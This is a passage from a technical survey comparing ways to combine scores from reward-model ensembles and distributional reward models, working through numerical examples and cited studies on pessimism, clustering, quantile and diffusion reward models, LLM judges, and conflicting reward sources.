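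| Entropic score, β = 1 | −2.40 | −0.18 | −0.92 | 0.5 |
| Variance penalty, β = 10 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.5 |
| Entropic score, β = 10 | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.515 | 0.5 |

At β = 1, both rules put D first. The variance penalty ties the other three, while the entropic score ranks B above C and C above A. The penalty also scores B and C below the lowest score any ensemble member gives them, which no reweighting of the ensemble could do. This happens when β is less than 2.4 for B, 1.2 for C and 0.6 for A. Hahami and colleagues point out the same problem in their illustration with eight high scores and two low ones.

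This happens because a higher score from one member can reduce the penalized score. If all ten members had given B −0.4, the variance would have been zero and the penalized score −0.4. Two of them gave it +5.6 instead, and the penalized score fell to −2.08. Raising a member's score lowers the penalized score once that member is more than β above the mean, because the variance penalty then grows faster than the mean. The entropic score always rises when a member's score rises, and here it goes from −0.40 to −0.18.

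B's two very high scores are still a reason to mark it down, because they could mean that the response is unlike anything in the comparison data, and then the other eight members may be unreliable too. B's real quality could also be below the lowest of the ten scores, as could an eleventh member's score. The variance penalty lowers the score for disagreement in either direction, which makes sense if unfamiliar responses tend to be overrated. The adversary in the entropic score can only use scores that some member gave, so it can't represent the possibility that all ten are too high.

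At β = 10, the variance penalty puts A, B and C just above D, while the entropic score puts only B and C above D and A below it. As β decreases, all three fall below D at β = 9.6 under the variance penalty. Under the entropic score, A falls below D at about 10.7 and B at about 8.3. These differences are small compared with the 6 points between A's two clusters, so at this level of pessimism the choice of rule matters mainly for responses that are nearly tied.

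Even the definition of variance can change a ranking this close. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by K, as this example does, while Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1. With ten members, dividing by K − 1 raises the variance from 5.76 to 6.4. At β = 10, A, B and C would still be tied, but their penalized score would fall to 0.48, below D's.

### What a small ensemble can estimate

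Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default, because ensembles usually have between three and ten members. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of the variance estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% with five members and 47% with ten. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. Higher cumulants are even harder to estimate.

The exact entropic formula also has problems in small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues note that its scores are too high on average, and that a single low score can dominate the result when β is small.

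For example, suppose that 20% of the reward models a training procedure could produce would score a response at −4 and the other 80% at +2, the same proportions as in A. An ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing no low-scoring member, in which case every rule discussed so far returns +2.

| Score from five members, β = 1 | Target | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error relative to −2.40 |
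|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic score | −2.40 | −1.16 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Variance penalty (dividing by K − 1) | −2.08 | −2.08 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference from −2.40, the entropic score of the full population. The variance penalty is closer to −2.40 on average but varies more from one ensemble to another, so its typical error is larger. The small size of the ensemble therefore does not favor the variance penalty here, though the result could differ for other distributions or values of β. Both errors are large enough that five members give little guidance about a response like A.

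The argument from sampling error also assumes that the members are a random sample from a larger population. That assumption fits an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seed, but not a fixed panel in which, for instance, five members judge helpfulness and five judge safety. The panel's ten scores are the complete distribution the developer wants to merge, so there is no unseen population whose variance needs estimating. Reducing the scores to their mean and variance loses the information about which groups disagree.

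### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues use the mean and the variance in a different way. They score each response as

S = (R − c)/σ²,

where R is the estimated reward and c is a baseline for the prompt. The baseline is the average reward of the possible responses, with each one weighted by 1/σ². The formula comes from minimizing the chance that a small update leaves the policy no better than its starting point, under the assumption of normally distributed errors.

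Subtracting the variance from the mean lowers the score of every uncertain response. Dividing the mean by the variance moves an uncertain response's score toward zero, so a response with a negative mean gets a higher score when the reward models disagree about it than when they agree it is bad.

Banerjee and colleagues ran simulations with 50 candidate responses and known, normally distributed errors, and measured how often an update failed to improve the policy. The failure rate was 16.3% with no correction for variance and 5.5% when they weighted the update by the inverse of the variance. Subtracting the full variance (λ = 1) raised the rate to 29.1%. Errors were equally likely to be positive or negative, so high variance didn't indicate that a response was overrated, but subtracting the variance still moved the policy away from uncertain responses.

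Division doesn't separate A, B and C either, because it uses the same two numbers. D has a variance of zero, so the formula would need a minimum variance to score D.

### Variance estimates from a single reward model

A developer can also estimate a variance without training an ensemble. A reward model usually turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. A Bayesian last layer treats those weights as uncertain and approximates their distribution after training with a normal distribution. For an embedding z, the standard deviation of the score is

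u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The matrix H summarizes the differences between the two embeddings in each training comparison. For a new response, u is small if the comparisons covered its features well and large if they rarely varied those features. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, this method ranked highest in most settings, although an ensemble of small heads did better after training on one of the three datasets.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) use a similar formula in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, but build the matrix from the embeddings themselves instead of their differences. The program inverts the matrix once, after which each response takes little extra computation. The theorem behind the method assumes an infinitely wide network, so its accuracy for real models has to be tested.

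They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with a 13-billion-parameter model supplying the gold reward. During policy training, the estimated uncertainty rose as the learned reward moved away from the gold reward. The variance across three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less well, particularly on a summarization task. Three members are very few for estimating a variance, because the estimate has a relative error of 100% when scores are normally distributed. But an ensemble of five such models also tracked the gap less well on that task, so the number of members may not be the whole explanation.

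Penalizing each response separately amounts to letting the adversary choose different last-layer weights for every response. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, makes the adversary choose one set of weights for the whole policy. Weights that lower one response's score may raise another's, so the worst case for the average is less severe than the average of the separate worst cases. They prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response on its own.

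Some reward models instead learn to predict a variance directly, including one that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested. *RewardUQ* treats this variance as noise in human judgments, so penalizing it would lower the scores of responses that people disagree about, even when the model has estimated that disagreement accurately.

A Bayesian last layer describes each response with one normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) then equals the entropic score exactly. This equality applies to the distribution the method assumes, which is symmetric and has a single peak. In the version *RewardUQ* tested, H depends on which responses were compared but not on which ones the raters preferred, so a response that divided the raters and one they agreed about would get the same u if they had the same embedding. The output contains no separate clusters,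 so no aggregation rule applied later could distinguish a response like A from one like B.

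## Which rules take account of the clusters?

The mean and the variance cannot separate A from B, but many other rules can. These rules still return a single number, which cannot show that the members' scores formed two clusters. At β = 1, for example, A's entropic score is −2.40, the same as that of a response that all ten members scored at −2.40. A training step that receives only this number would treat the two responses alike.

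A rule can therefore only determine how a split changes the score. If a later step should treat a split differently from a low score, for instance by declining to choose, the pipeline must keep all the members' scores until that step.

Rules that depend on where the clusters lie and how many members each one holds can be called "mode-preserving". The term is not established and fits only loosely, because the clusters affect the combined score but are not preserved in it.

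### Minimum, median and low quantile

The simplest of these rules sort the members' scores and take the one at a fixed position. The minimum is the lowest score. The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two when the number of members is even. A low quantile lies between the minimum and the median. With ten members, the 25th percentile can be defined as the third-lowest score, because three is the smallest number of scores that makes up at least a quarter of the ten.

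The minimum doesn't depend on how many members gave the low score, so it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. Suppose each member wrongly gives a very low score to 2% of good responses, independently of the others. The minimum is then wrong for 10% of good responses with five members, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred.

The median ignores how far the other scores lie from the middle. This protects it against a single faulty member, which Coste and colleagues see as the mean's weak point, but it also hides a minority of members whose scores differ sharply from the rest. A's median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the two low scores were −400.

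The members split evenly on C, and the median is 0.8, a score that no member gave. The median also depends heavily on how many members are in each cluster. If one member moved from the lower cluster to the upper one, the median would rise by 2.4, to 3.2, while the mean would rise by only 0.48.

The third-lowest score reflects a minority's low scores only if the minority has at least three members. For A it is 2, but it would fall to −4 if one more member joined the two that score A low.

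### The average of the worst scores

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages the lowest fraction α of the scores. With ten members and α = 40%, it averages the four lowest, which gives (−4 − 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = −1 for A. The result depends on how many low scores there are and how low they are, but not on the scores above the cutoff.

CVaR can also be interpreted as the score when an adversary chooses the members' weights. Unlike the adversary behind the entropic score, this one is not penalized for changing the weights, but it cannot give any member a weight above 1/(αK). With ten members and α = 40%, the limit is 0.25, so the adversary puts a quarter of the weight on each of the four lowest scores.

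CVaR and the entropic score both move from the mean to the minimum as pessimism increases. In this example, they rank the responses the same way at strong pessimism but not at mild pessimism, where CVaR ranks A first and B last, while the entropic score ranks B first and A last.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine lowest scores (CVaR, α = 90%) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
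| Entropic score, β = 10 | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.515 | 0.500 |

Averaging the nine lowest scores drops the highest one, which is a 5.6 for B but only a 2 for A. The entropic score keeps all ten and gives extra weight to scores far below the average, which lowers A's combined score the most. A developer who wants mild pessimism therefore has to choose between discarding unusually high scores and giving extra weight to unusually low ones.

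### Rules based on clusters

Other rules first group the scores into clusters. A simple method starts a new cluster wherever two neighboring scores differ by more than 1 point, and scores each cluster by the average of its members. One rule then returns the score of the largest cluster. Another returns the lowest score among clusters that meet a minimum size, so that a single faulty reward model can't decide the result.

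When the split is clear, the minimum-size rule adds little. For A, B, C and D, the lowest cluster with at least three members has the same score as the third-lowest member. The two rules differ when the low scores are spread out. Suppose seven members score a response at 2 and the other three score it at −2, −4 and −6. The third-lowest score is −2, but the minimum-size rule returns 2. It discards the three low scores because they are too far apart to form a cluster, even though all three indicate a bad response.

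The largest-cluster rule cannot produce a score for C, where both clusters have five members. It is also unstable when the members' scores are close to the boundary between forming one cluster and forming two. In the next example, four of the five members' scores are fixed at −1, −0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, and only the fifth changes.

| Fifth member | Clusters | Mean | Median | Largest cluster | Lowest cluster with at least two members |
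|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 low, 2 high | 0.18 | 0.1 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| 0.2 | One cluster of 5 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 2 low, 3 high | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.97 | −0.90 |

A change of 0.2 in one member's score moves the mean by 0.04 and the largest-cluster score by 1.53. Retraining a member with another random seed could easily change its score by 0.2. In the last column, raising the fifth score from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the result by 1.1 points, because the member leaves the low cluster and no longer pulls up that cluster's average.

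Other clustering methods replace the 1-point gap with another setting, such as the number of clusters or the amount of smoothing. With only five or ten scores, the result can depend as much on that setting as on the scores.

### Votes and random members

The share of members whose score is above a bar works like a vote. With the bar at 0, which is the reference answer's score, the shares are 80% for A, 20% for B, 50% for C and 100% for D. The rule ignores how far each score is from the bar, so a policy trained on it gains nothing by raising a member's score from 0.1 to 3. The bar's position matters a great deal, since moving it from 0 to 1 takes D from 100% to 0%, though it leaves the other three unchanged.

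Another option is to score each episode (one response from the policy) with a randomly drawn member of the ensemble. For A, this gives +2 in 80% of episodes and −4 in the rest, which averages to 0.8, the same as the mean. If the size of each training update is proportional to the score, the updates also average out to those from the mean, with more noise, so the policy would learn roughly what it would have learned from the mean.

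A random draw matters more when the pipeline selects among responses. Suppose each row of the original table lists the members' scores in the same order. Then the first five members score C highest, the next three score A highest and the last two score B highest. Drawing one member and taking its highest-scoring response selects C 50% of the time, A 30% and B 20%. It never selects D, even though D is the only response that every member scores above the reference.

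Voting theorists call this procedure random dictatorship. Unlike the Borda count, it prevents a group from gaining by misreporting its preferences if each member represents a different group of people, because a group's report only counts when its own member is drawn.

### The four responses under each rule

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −4 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.5 | D |
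| Third-lowest score | 2 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Median | 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| Average of the four lowest | −1 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.5 | D |
| Largest cluster | 2 | −0.4 | 3.2 or −1.6 | 0.5 | A or C |
| Lowest cluster with at least two members | −4 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.5 | D |
| Lowest cluster with at least three members | 2 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Share above 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 100% | D |
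| Share above 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0% | A |
| One random member | +2 or −4 | −0.4 or +5.6 | +3.2 or −1.6 | 0.5 | C, A or B |

Most of these rules select either A or D. For the minimum, the quantile and the rules with a minimum cluster size, the choice depends on whether two members out of ten are enough to count. The scores alone can't determine whether two should be enough. A cutoff of three members discards the most useful information in the ensemble if the two low scores come from members that detect a real defect, but a cutoff of two lets two badly trained members veto a good response.

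### Predicting quantiles

Some reward models output a whole distribution for each response, which gives these rules more to work with than ten scores. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains small linear layers on a frozen language model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the ratings for each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. If q is the prediction for the quantile at level τ and y is the rating in the data, the loss is

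τ · (y − q) when y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) when y < q.

At τ = 0.1, the loss for predicting one point too high is nine times the loss for predicting one point too low. The loss is smallest when 10% of the ratings fall below the prediction q. If similar responses got a rating of −4 in 20% of cases and +2 in the rest, the lowest 20% of quantiles would be −4 and the others +2. Two clusters of ratings thus appear as two flat stretches of quantiles with a jump between them.

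A second network then uses only the prompt to assign each attribute a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The final quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level. This differs from mixing the distributions, although Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution. Suppose every quantile for helpfulness is +2 and every quantile for harmlessness is −4, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A true mixture would have 80% of its mass at +2 and 20% at −4, like response A. The weighted average instead puts every quantile at 0.8, which gives a single peak. Averaging therefore removes clusters caused by differences between attributes, though clusters caused by raters who disagree about one attribute can survive.

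The developer can then summarize the distribution with a score that emphasizes low values. Dorka uses the average of −exp(−λr), which ranks responses in the same order as the entropic score with β = 1/λ. The two can still have different effects in policy training, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters. With λ = 1, A scores 10.4 points below D under this utility and 2.9 points below D under the entropic score.

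On RewardBench, the quantile model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a model that predicts one value per attribute, and 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. All three use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. RewardBench only tests which of two responses gets the higher single score, so the small lead over ArmoRM is little evidence that the predicted distributions are accurate.

### Generating scores by removing noise

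The diffusion reward model from Wang, He and colleagues doesn't fix the number of quantiles in advance. Like diffusion models that generate images, it learns to turn random noise into realistic data, in this case ratings of a response on 19 attributes. Training mixes the true ratings with random noise, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the noise level and a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, counted only for attributes that someone rated.

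To score a new response, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. It does this from 32 different starting points to get 32 sampled scores. If similar responses received both high and low ratings in the training data, some of these scores can be high and others low. The model generates the samples in parallel, so scoring takes only about 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary reward model of the same size.

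A second version is trained on comparisons, which contain no ratings. Wang, He and colleagues therefore give the preferred and rejected responses artificial targets, 1 point apart and centered on zero, and add a Bradley-Terry loss. Two peaks in this version's output could simply mean that similar responses won some comparisons and lost others.

By default, the model averages its samples, then averages across the attributes. Wang, He and colleagues also used this average to train a policy, so averaging removed any clusters before the policy received its reward. The main benchmark results use the same average. According to the paper, the comparison with ArmoRM and a quantile model uses matched data and the same base model, but the quantile model it lists is built on Llama 3.1 and the diffusion model on Llama 3.

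| Model | Average of six scores | RMB | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 66.2 | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| ArmoRM | 62.3 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| Quantile | 64.1 | 61.1 | 64.7 |

The diffusion model has the highest overall average, but the quantile model comes first if RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, is excluded. URM, which can only output normal distributions, averaged 66.1 across all six benchmarks, almost the same as the diffusion model. These results are little evidence that representing several peaks improves the average score.

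The sampling settings raise another doubt. At each step, the model multiplies the effect of the prompt and response on the predicted noise by 7. A factor of 1 would sample from the distribution it learned, but that lowered its RewardBench v2 result from 65.6 to 57.6. Using 100 steps instead of ten should follow the noise-removal process more closely, but the result fell to 49.4. The settings that rank responses best are therefore probably not the ones that reproduce the learned distribution most closely, and a rule that relies on the positions of the peaks would need its own tests.

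### Reweighting the members

A developer can also keep an ensemble and change how much each member counts for each response. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a process reward model, which scores a partly finished solution by estimating the probability that it will end in a correct answer. The paper's model, BayesianPRM, has 20 scoring heads on one shared base model. Each head includes a fixed random network, which keeps the heads from converging on the same scores.

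The training data give the number of correct answers among 16 attempts to finish each partial solution. A separate network learns from held-out data which heads predict these counts well, and assigns each head a reliability weight ρᵢ. The second step shifts weight toward low scores:

final weight of head i ∝ ρᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/β), with β = 0.05.

The result is the average score under the final weights. This is the same kind of adversary as in the entropic score, but it starts from the reliability weights. The result also leaves out the penalty for reweighting, which makes it more pessimistic. For A with equal reliability weights and β = 1, it would be −3.94 instead of −2.40.

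With β = 0.05, the second step has a strong effect when the heads form separate clusters. Suppose 16 heads give a solution a 0.9 chance of success and four give it 0.3. If the heads are equally reliable, the mean is 0.78 but the reweighted score is 0.30. For the score to reach 0.6, halfway between the clusters, the first step would have to give the upper cluster about 160,000 times as much weight as the lower one. Because the training objective in effect raises each head's likelihood to the 20th power, the first step can produce very uneven weights, but only when the data clearly favor one cluster.

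Without the penalty, a higher score from one head can also lower the result. With two equally reliable heads at 0.50 and 0.55, the result is 0.513. If the second head's score rises to 0.70, that head loses so much weight that the result falls to 0.504, whereas the entropic score would rise.

Qiao and colleagues tested the model by using it to choose the best of 16 answers to visual reasoning questions. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 56.50%, compared with 55.35% for a plain average of the heads. Reliability weighting alone reached about 55.7% and the shift toward low scores alone about 55.9%, so both steps seem to help. The gains are modest compared with the variation between training seeds, which was 0.5 to 1.1 points on individual benchmarks.

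Qiao and colleagues use pessimism mainly to correct overestimates rather than to handle disagreement among the heads. Stronger models often produce the attempts used as training data, so the reward model learns how likely a strong model is to finish a solution. A weaker model succeeds less often, so all the heads tend to score its attempts too high. Shifting weight toward low scores partly corrects this, but the result can never fall below the lowest head's score. As Qiao and colleagues acknowledge, the method also corrects scores only downward, so it works best when most errors are overestimates.

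### Mean against mode in language-model judges

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, directly compared the mean of a distribution with its mode, using language models as judges. When a model is asked to score a response from 1 to 9, for example, it assigns a probability to each possible score. The usual approach takes the mode, which is the most probable score. The alternative takes the mean, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities.

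The experiment covered four judge models, several prompt formats and two benchmarks, and the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the difference. Suppose a judge puts 60% probability on a score of 7 and 40% on an 8 for one response, and 60% on a 7 and 40% on a 6 for another. The responses tie under the mode, which is 7 for both, but their means are 7.4 and 6.6.

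When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time, the mode tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. The mean picked the better response in 72% of these ties, while the mode got half credit for each. This difference accounts for about 3.7 points of the mean's 4.0-point lead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mode tied on 35% of pairs, and the ties account for about 6.7 points of the mean's 7.1-point lead.

Other rules did better than the mode, especially when the scale ran from 1 to 99:

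| Accuracy on RewardBench | GPT-4o, 9 levels | GPT-4o, 99 levels | Llama, 9 levels | Llama, 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 81.7% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Median | 84.6% | 85.2% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| 1st percentile | 84.3% | 86.4% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 86.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4% | 86.7% | 79.9% | 79.7% |

The risk-averse mean subtracts from the mean the lower semi-deviation, which is like a standard deviation but counts only scores below the mean. Unlike an ordinary penalty on the standard deviation, it gives A, B and C different scores (−1.35, −0.27 and −0.90) without clustering. Its advantage over the mean in this experiment was small, at most 0.6 points in the table.

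These results are evidence against picking the single most probable score, but not against every rule that responds to clusters, since on the finer scale the 1st percentile came within a point of the mean. They are also weaker evidence against using an ensemble's largest cluster than against using a judge's mode, because a cluster's average can take any value and two responses would rarely tie.

The experiment also provides little evidence about opposing camps. The scores come from one judge's uncertainty about its own answer, and GPT-4o's distributions had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the 9-point scale. In most cases the judge was probably dividing its probability between neighboring scores. For MT-Bench, the second benchmark, the accuracy figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not train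 policies on the scores.

A judge's reasoning can remove the spread in its scores before any rule is applied. When a judge wrote out an explanation first, its scores became more concentrated, apparently because the explanation committed it to one line of argument. When judges scored responses one at a time, skipping the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points for the mean and 1.4 for the mode.

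Another test shows the value of keeping the distribution until the decision. A judge's preference between two responses can depend on which one it sees first, so Wang, Zhang and Choi had the judge compare each pair in both orders. In one setup, the judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which could prefer either response or call a tie. Taking the most probable verdict from each order and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%. When the two orders favor different responses, the separate verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities still show which preference was stronger.

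## How does the choice of rule change a cautious decision?

A cautious system often chooses between a risky response and a safe fallback. It can err by missing a hazard that only a few of the reward models detect, or by refusing a good response because the models' scores are far apart.

Responses A and B from the ten-member example show how the aggregation rule affects both mistakes. Eight members gave A +2 and two gave it −4, while eight gave B −0.4 and two gave it +5.6. Suppose A contains a dangerous error that only the two low-scoring members detect, and B is an unusually good answer that only the two high-scoring members recognize. The system should then use B and replace A with the fallback, a polite refusal. All ten members score the refusal at −0.5, and the system uses a response only if its combined score is higher than that.

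| Rule | A | B | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | Uses both and misses the hazard |
| Median | 2 | −0.4 | Uses both and misses the hazard |
| Third-lowest score | 2 | −0.4 | Uses both and misses the hazard |
| Variance penalty, β = 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | Uses both and misses the hazard |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | −2.08 | −2.08 | Refuses both and loses the good answer |
| Average of the four lowest | −1 | −0.4 | Refuses A and uses B |
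| Entropic score, β = 1 | −2.40 | −0.18 | Refuses A and uses B |
| Minimum | −4 | −0.4 | Refuses A and uses B |

No rule based only on the mean and variance can get both decisions right, because A and B have the same mean and variance. Under the variance penalty, both score 0.8 − 5.76λ, so the system uses both if λ is below about 0.23 and refuses both if λ is higher. At β = 1, where λ is 0.5, the system replaces B with a refusal that every ensemble member scores lower than B.

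The last three rules do well here partly because of the assumptions about A and B. If the two low scores for A came from badly trained members, A would be a good response, and all three rules would reject it. If the members scored the fallback at 0 instead of −0.5, these rules would also reject B.

### Caution that grows for harmless reasons

A variance penalty lowers B's score because two members score it much higher than the others do. The penalty can also rank a response below one that every member scored lower. If five members give a response 2 and five give it 9, its mean is 5.5 and its variance is 12.25, so with λ = 0.5 it scores −0.63. Response D scores higher, at 0.5, because every member gave it 0.5 and it has no variance to penalize.

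The minimum becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows, even when the members' errors are only ordinary noise. Suppose a response is really 1 point better than the fallback, and each member's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Relative to the fallback, the lowest score averages −0.16 with five members, −0.54 with ten and −1.51 with a hundred. The chance that every member scores the response above the fallback is 84% with one member, 42% with five and 18% with ten. The entropic score also falls as the ensemble grows, but at β = 1 it levels off at 0.5, still above the fallback.

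If the errors are equally large for every candidate, taking the minimum lowers every candidate's score by the same amount on average and changes their ranking little. It does damage when a response is compared with a fallback whose score is fixed, or with safer-looking responses on which the members happen to make smaller errors.

### A comparison on harmful responses

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran their jailbreak test on the two variants of their reward model that predict a distribution of scores, both trained on the combined comparisons. One variant can predict only a normal distribution, and the other can predict any shape. They ranked responses by either the mean of the predicted distribution or its 1st percentile. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is μ − 2.33σ, so this cautious ranking applies an ordinary penalty on the standard deviation.

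| Predicted distribution | Ranked by | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Any shape | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Any shape | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For comparison, the ordinary reward model's rate was 25.1%. Caution helped with both distributions, but almost twice as much when the model could represent the distribution's shape. In that case, it did not reduce accuracy on helpfulness.

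This fits the idea that a standard deviation doesn't capture all the information in a long lower tail. But the evidence is limited, because the two models may differ in ways other than the shape of their predictions, and the test covers only one dataset and no ensembles.

### Two conflicting rewards in a small kitchen

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) is the closest controlled comparison of ways to merge conflicting rewards. In its opening example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words would be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices would be confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule suggests, gives poor results because every candidate reward function is very unlikely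 under one source or the other. The paper instead aims for a wider distribution of reward functions that reflects the conflict.

The agent can learn more about Alice's wishes later, so it should avoid destroying options in the meantime. In each state s, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − w · E_r[max(Q_r(s, wait) − Q_r(s, a), 0)].

Q_r(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could earn under reward function r after taking action a, and Q(s, a) is the value for the task. The second term averages the losses over the reward functions in the distribution, and w sets the weight of that average. The average leaves out gains, so a gain under one reward function cannot offset a loss under another.

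The test takes place in a grid world with a supply of flour. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. It can't reverse any of these steps, so making dough, for example, uses up flour that could have become pasta.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the combined distribution to have four properties. It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one of the two inputs, in case each input is wrong about a different feature. It should also include compromises between the inputs, so if Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, it should allow that she might like a flight of medium length and price. When both inputs lead to the same behavior, the distribution should mostly lead to it too. Finally, the behaviors that the two inputs favor should be about equally common, even if one input uses much larger numbers.

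They compare seven methods:

| Method | Reward functions in the distribution | Mixes features | Covers compromises | Keeps agreed behavior | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of the inputs | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gaussian | A normal distribution around the inputs' average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Averages of the inputs | Weighted averages with random weights | No | No | Partly | Roughly |
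| Averages of mixtures | Weighted averages of all feature mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Roughly |
| Uniform points | All feature mixtures, equally likely | Yes | No | Weakly | Yes |
| MIRD | Reward functions that explain a blend of both behaviors | No | No | Fully | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | The same, with behaviors from all feature mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |

A feature mixture takes each food's weight from one of the two inputs. "Fully" means that the distribution keeps every aspect of behavior on which the inputs agree. "Partly" means that it keeps the shared behavior only when the inputs lead to the same behavior in every respect. "Weakly" also requires all the feature mixtures to lead to that behavior.

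Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), the paper's own method, simulates a set of runs in which a random proportion follow one input reward function and the rest follow the other. It then infers a single reward function that would explain the whole set, and repeats the process to build a distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any reward function from this distribution earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two inputs.

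In one experiment, the first input gave cake a weight of 1. The second gave it about 0.1, and came from a method that infers preferences from the state of the kitchen, which already contained a cake. The agent baked another cake under six methods of combining the inputs, but not under the Gaussian method. That method's distribution for the weight of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This implies a 22% chance that the weight is negative, even though both inputs were positive, so the agent held back in case Alice disliked cake.

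The width of that distribution comes from an assumed error in each input, so it stays the same however close the inputs are. But even a normal distribution fitted to the two actual weights, 0.1 and 1, would imply an 11% chance that cake is bad. The variance penalty similarly gives B a lower score than any member of the ensemble does. The methods that used only the inputs' own values, or averages of them, gave cake only positive weights.

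A rule that keeps to the input rewards can also make an agent less careful. In another experiment, one input gave cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, and the other did the reverse. Both gave pasta a weight of 1. Since either cake or toast scored highest under each input, MIRD let the agent make dough, which is useful for both. The methods that mix features also allowed for Alice wanting neither cake nor toast, so the agent kept the flour in case she wanted pasta.

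The better behavior depends on how wrong the inputs might be. It makes sense to make dough if one of the inputs is right, but to keep the flour if each is wrong about one food. A distribution that protects against more kinds of error gives the agent less reason to act. The paper treats this tradeoff as unavoidable for any method.

The scale of the inputs also caused problems. When one input gave toast a weight of 1 and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7, adding the inputs always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor an outcome just because its weight was larger, though they sometimes led the agent to do nothing when it could safely have made dough.

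The kitchen is a toy world with two inputs, five features and rewards that are linear in those features, and the planner has an exact model of what every action does. The results show how a normal distribution can create a risk that appears in neither source, but not how often that would happen with reward models that score text.

### Lava and a pot of gold

MIRD builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which studies hazards that a designer had not thought of. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot later meets lava, which the reward function doesn't mention.

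Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. A candidate for the true reward is likely if the written function leads to behavior in the training environment that scores well under that candidate. The training maps contained no lava, so a candidate that punishes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot samples many candidates and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. Lava covered 5% of the test maps, and robots that planned this way entered it less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

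The same caution makes the robot avoid good things it has never seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid "a giant pot of gold", because some candidate reward functions give gold a low value. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Their appendix describes two choices that also matter for reward-model ensembles. One is where to set zero on the reward scale. If option 2 scores 0 under every candidate reward function, a worst-case planner picks option 1 only when every candidate scores it above 0. The zero point therefore determines which option the planner falls back on. They tried three ways to set it, and using the average features from the training environment worked best.

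The other choice is whether to take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one candidate scores two steps at −3 and +2, and another scores them at +2 and −3. The worst total for the path is −1, but the sum of the worst scores at each step is −6. The stepwise version worked much better in the lava experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the whole-path version needs a single sampled candidate that gives pessimistic scores to every kind of terrain.

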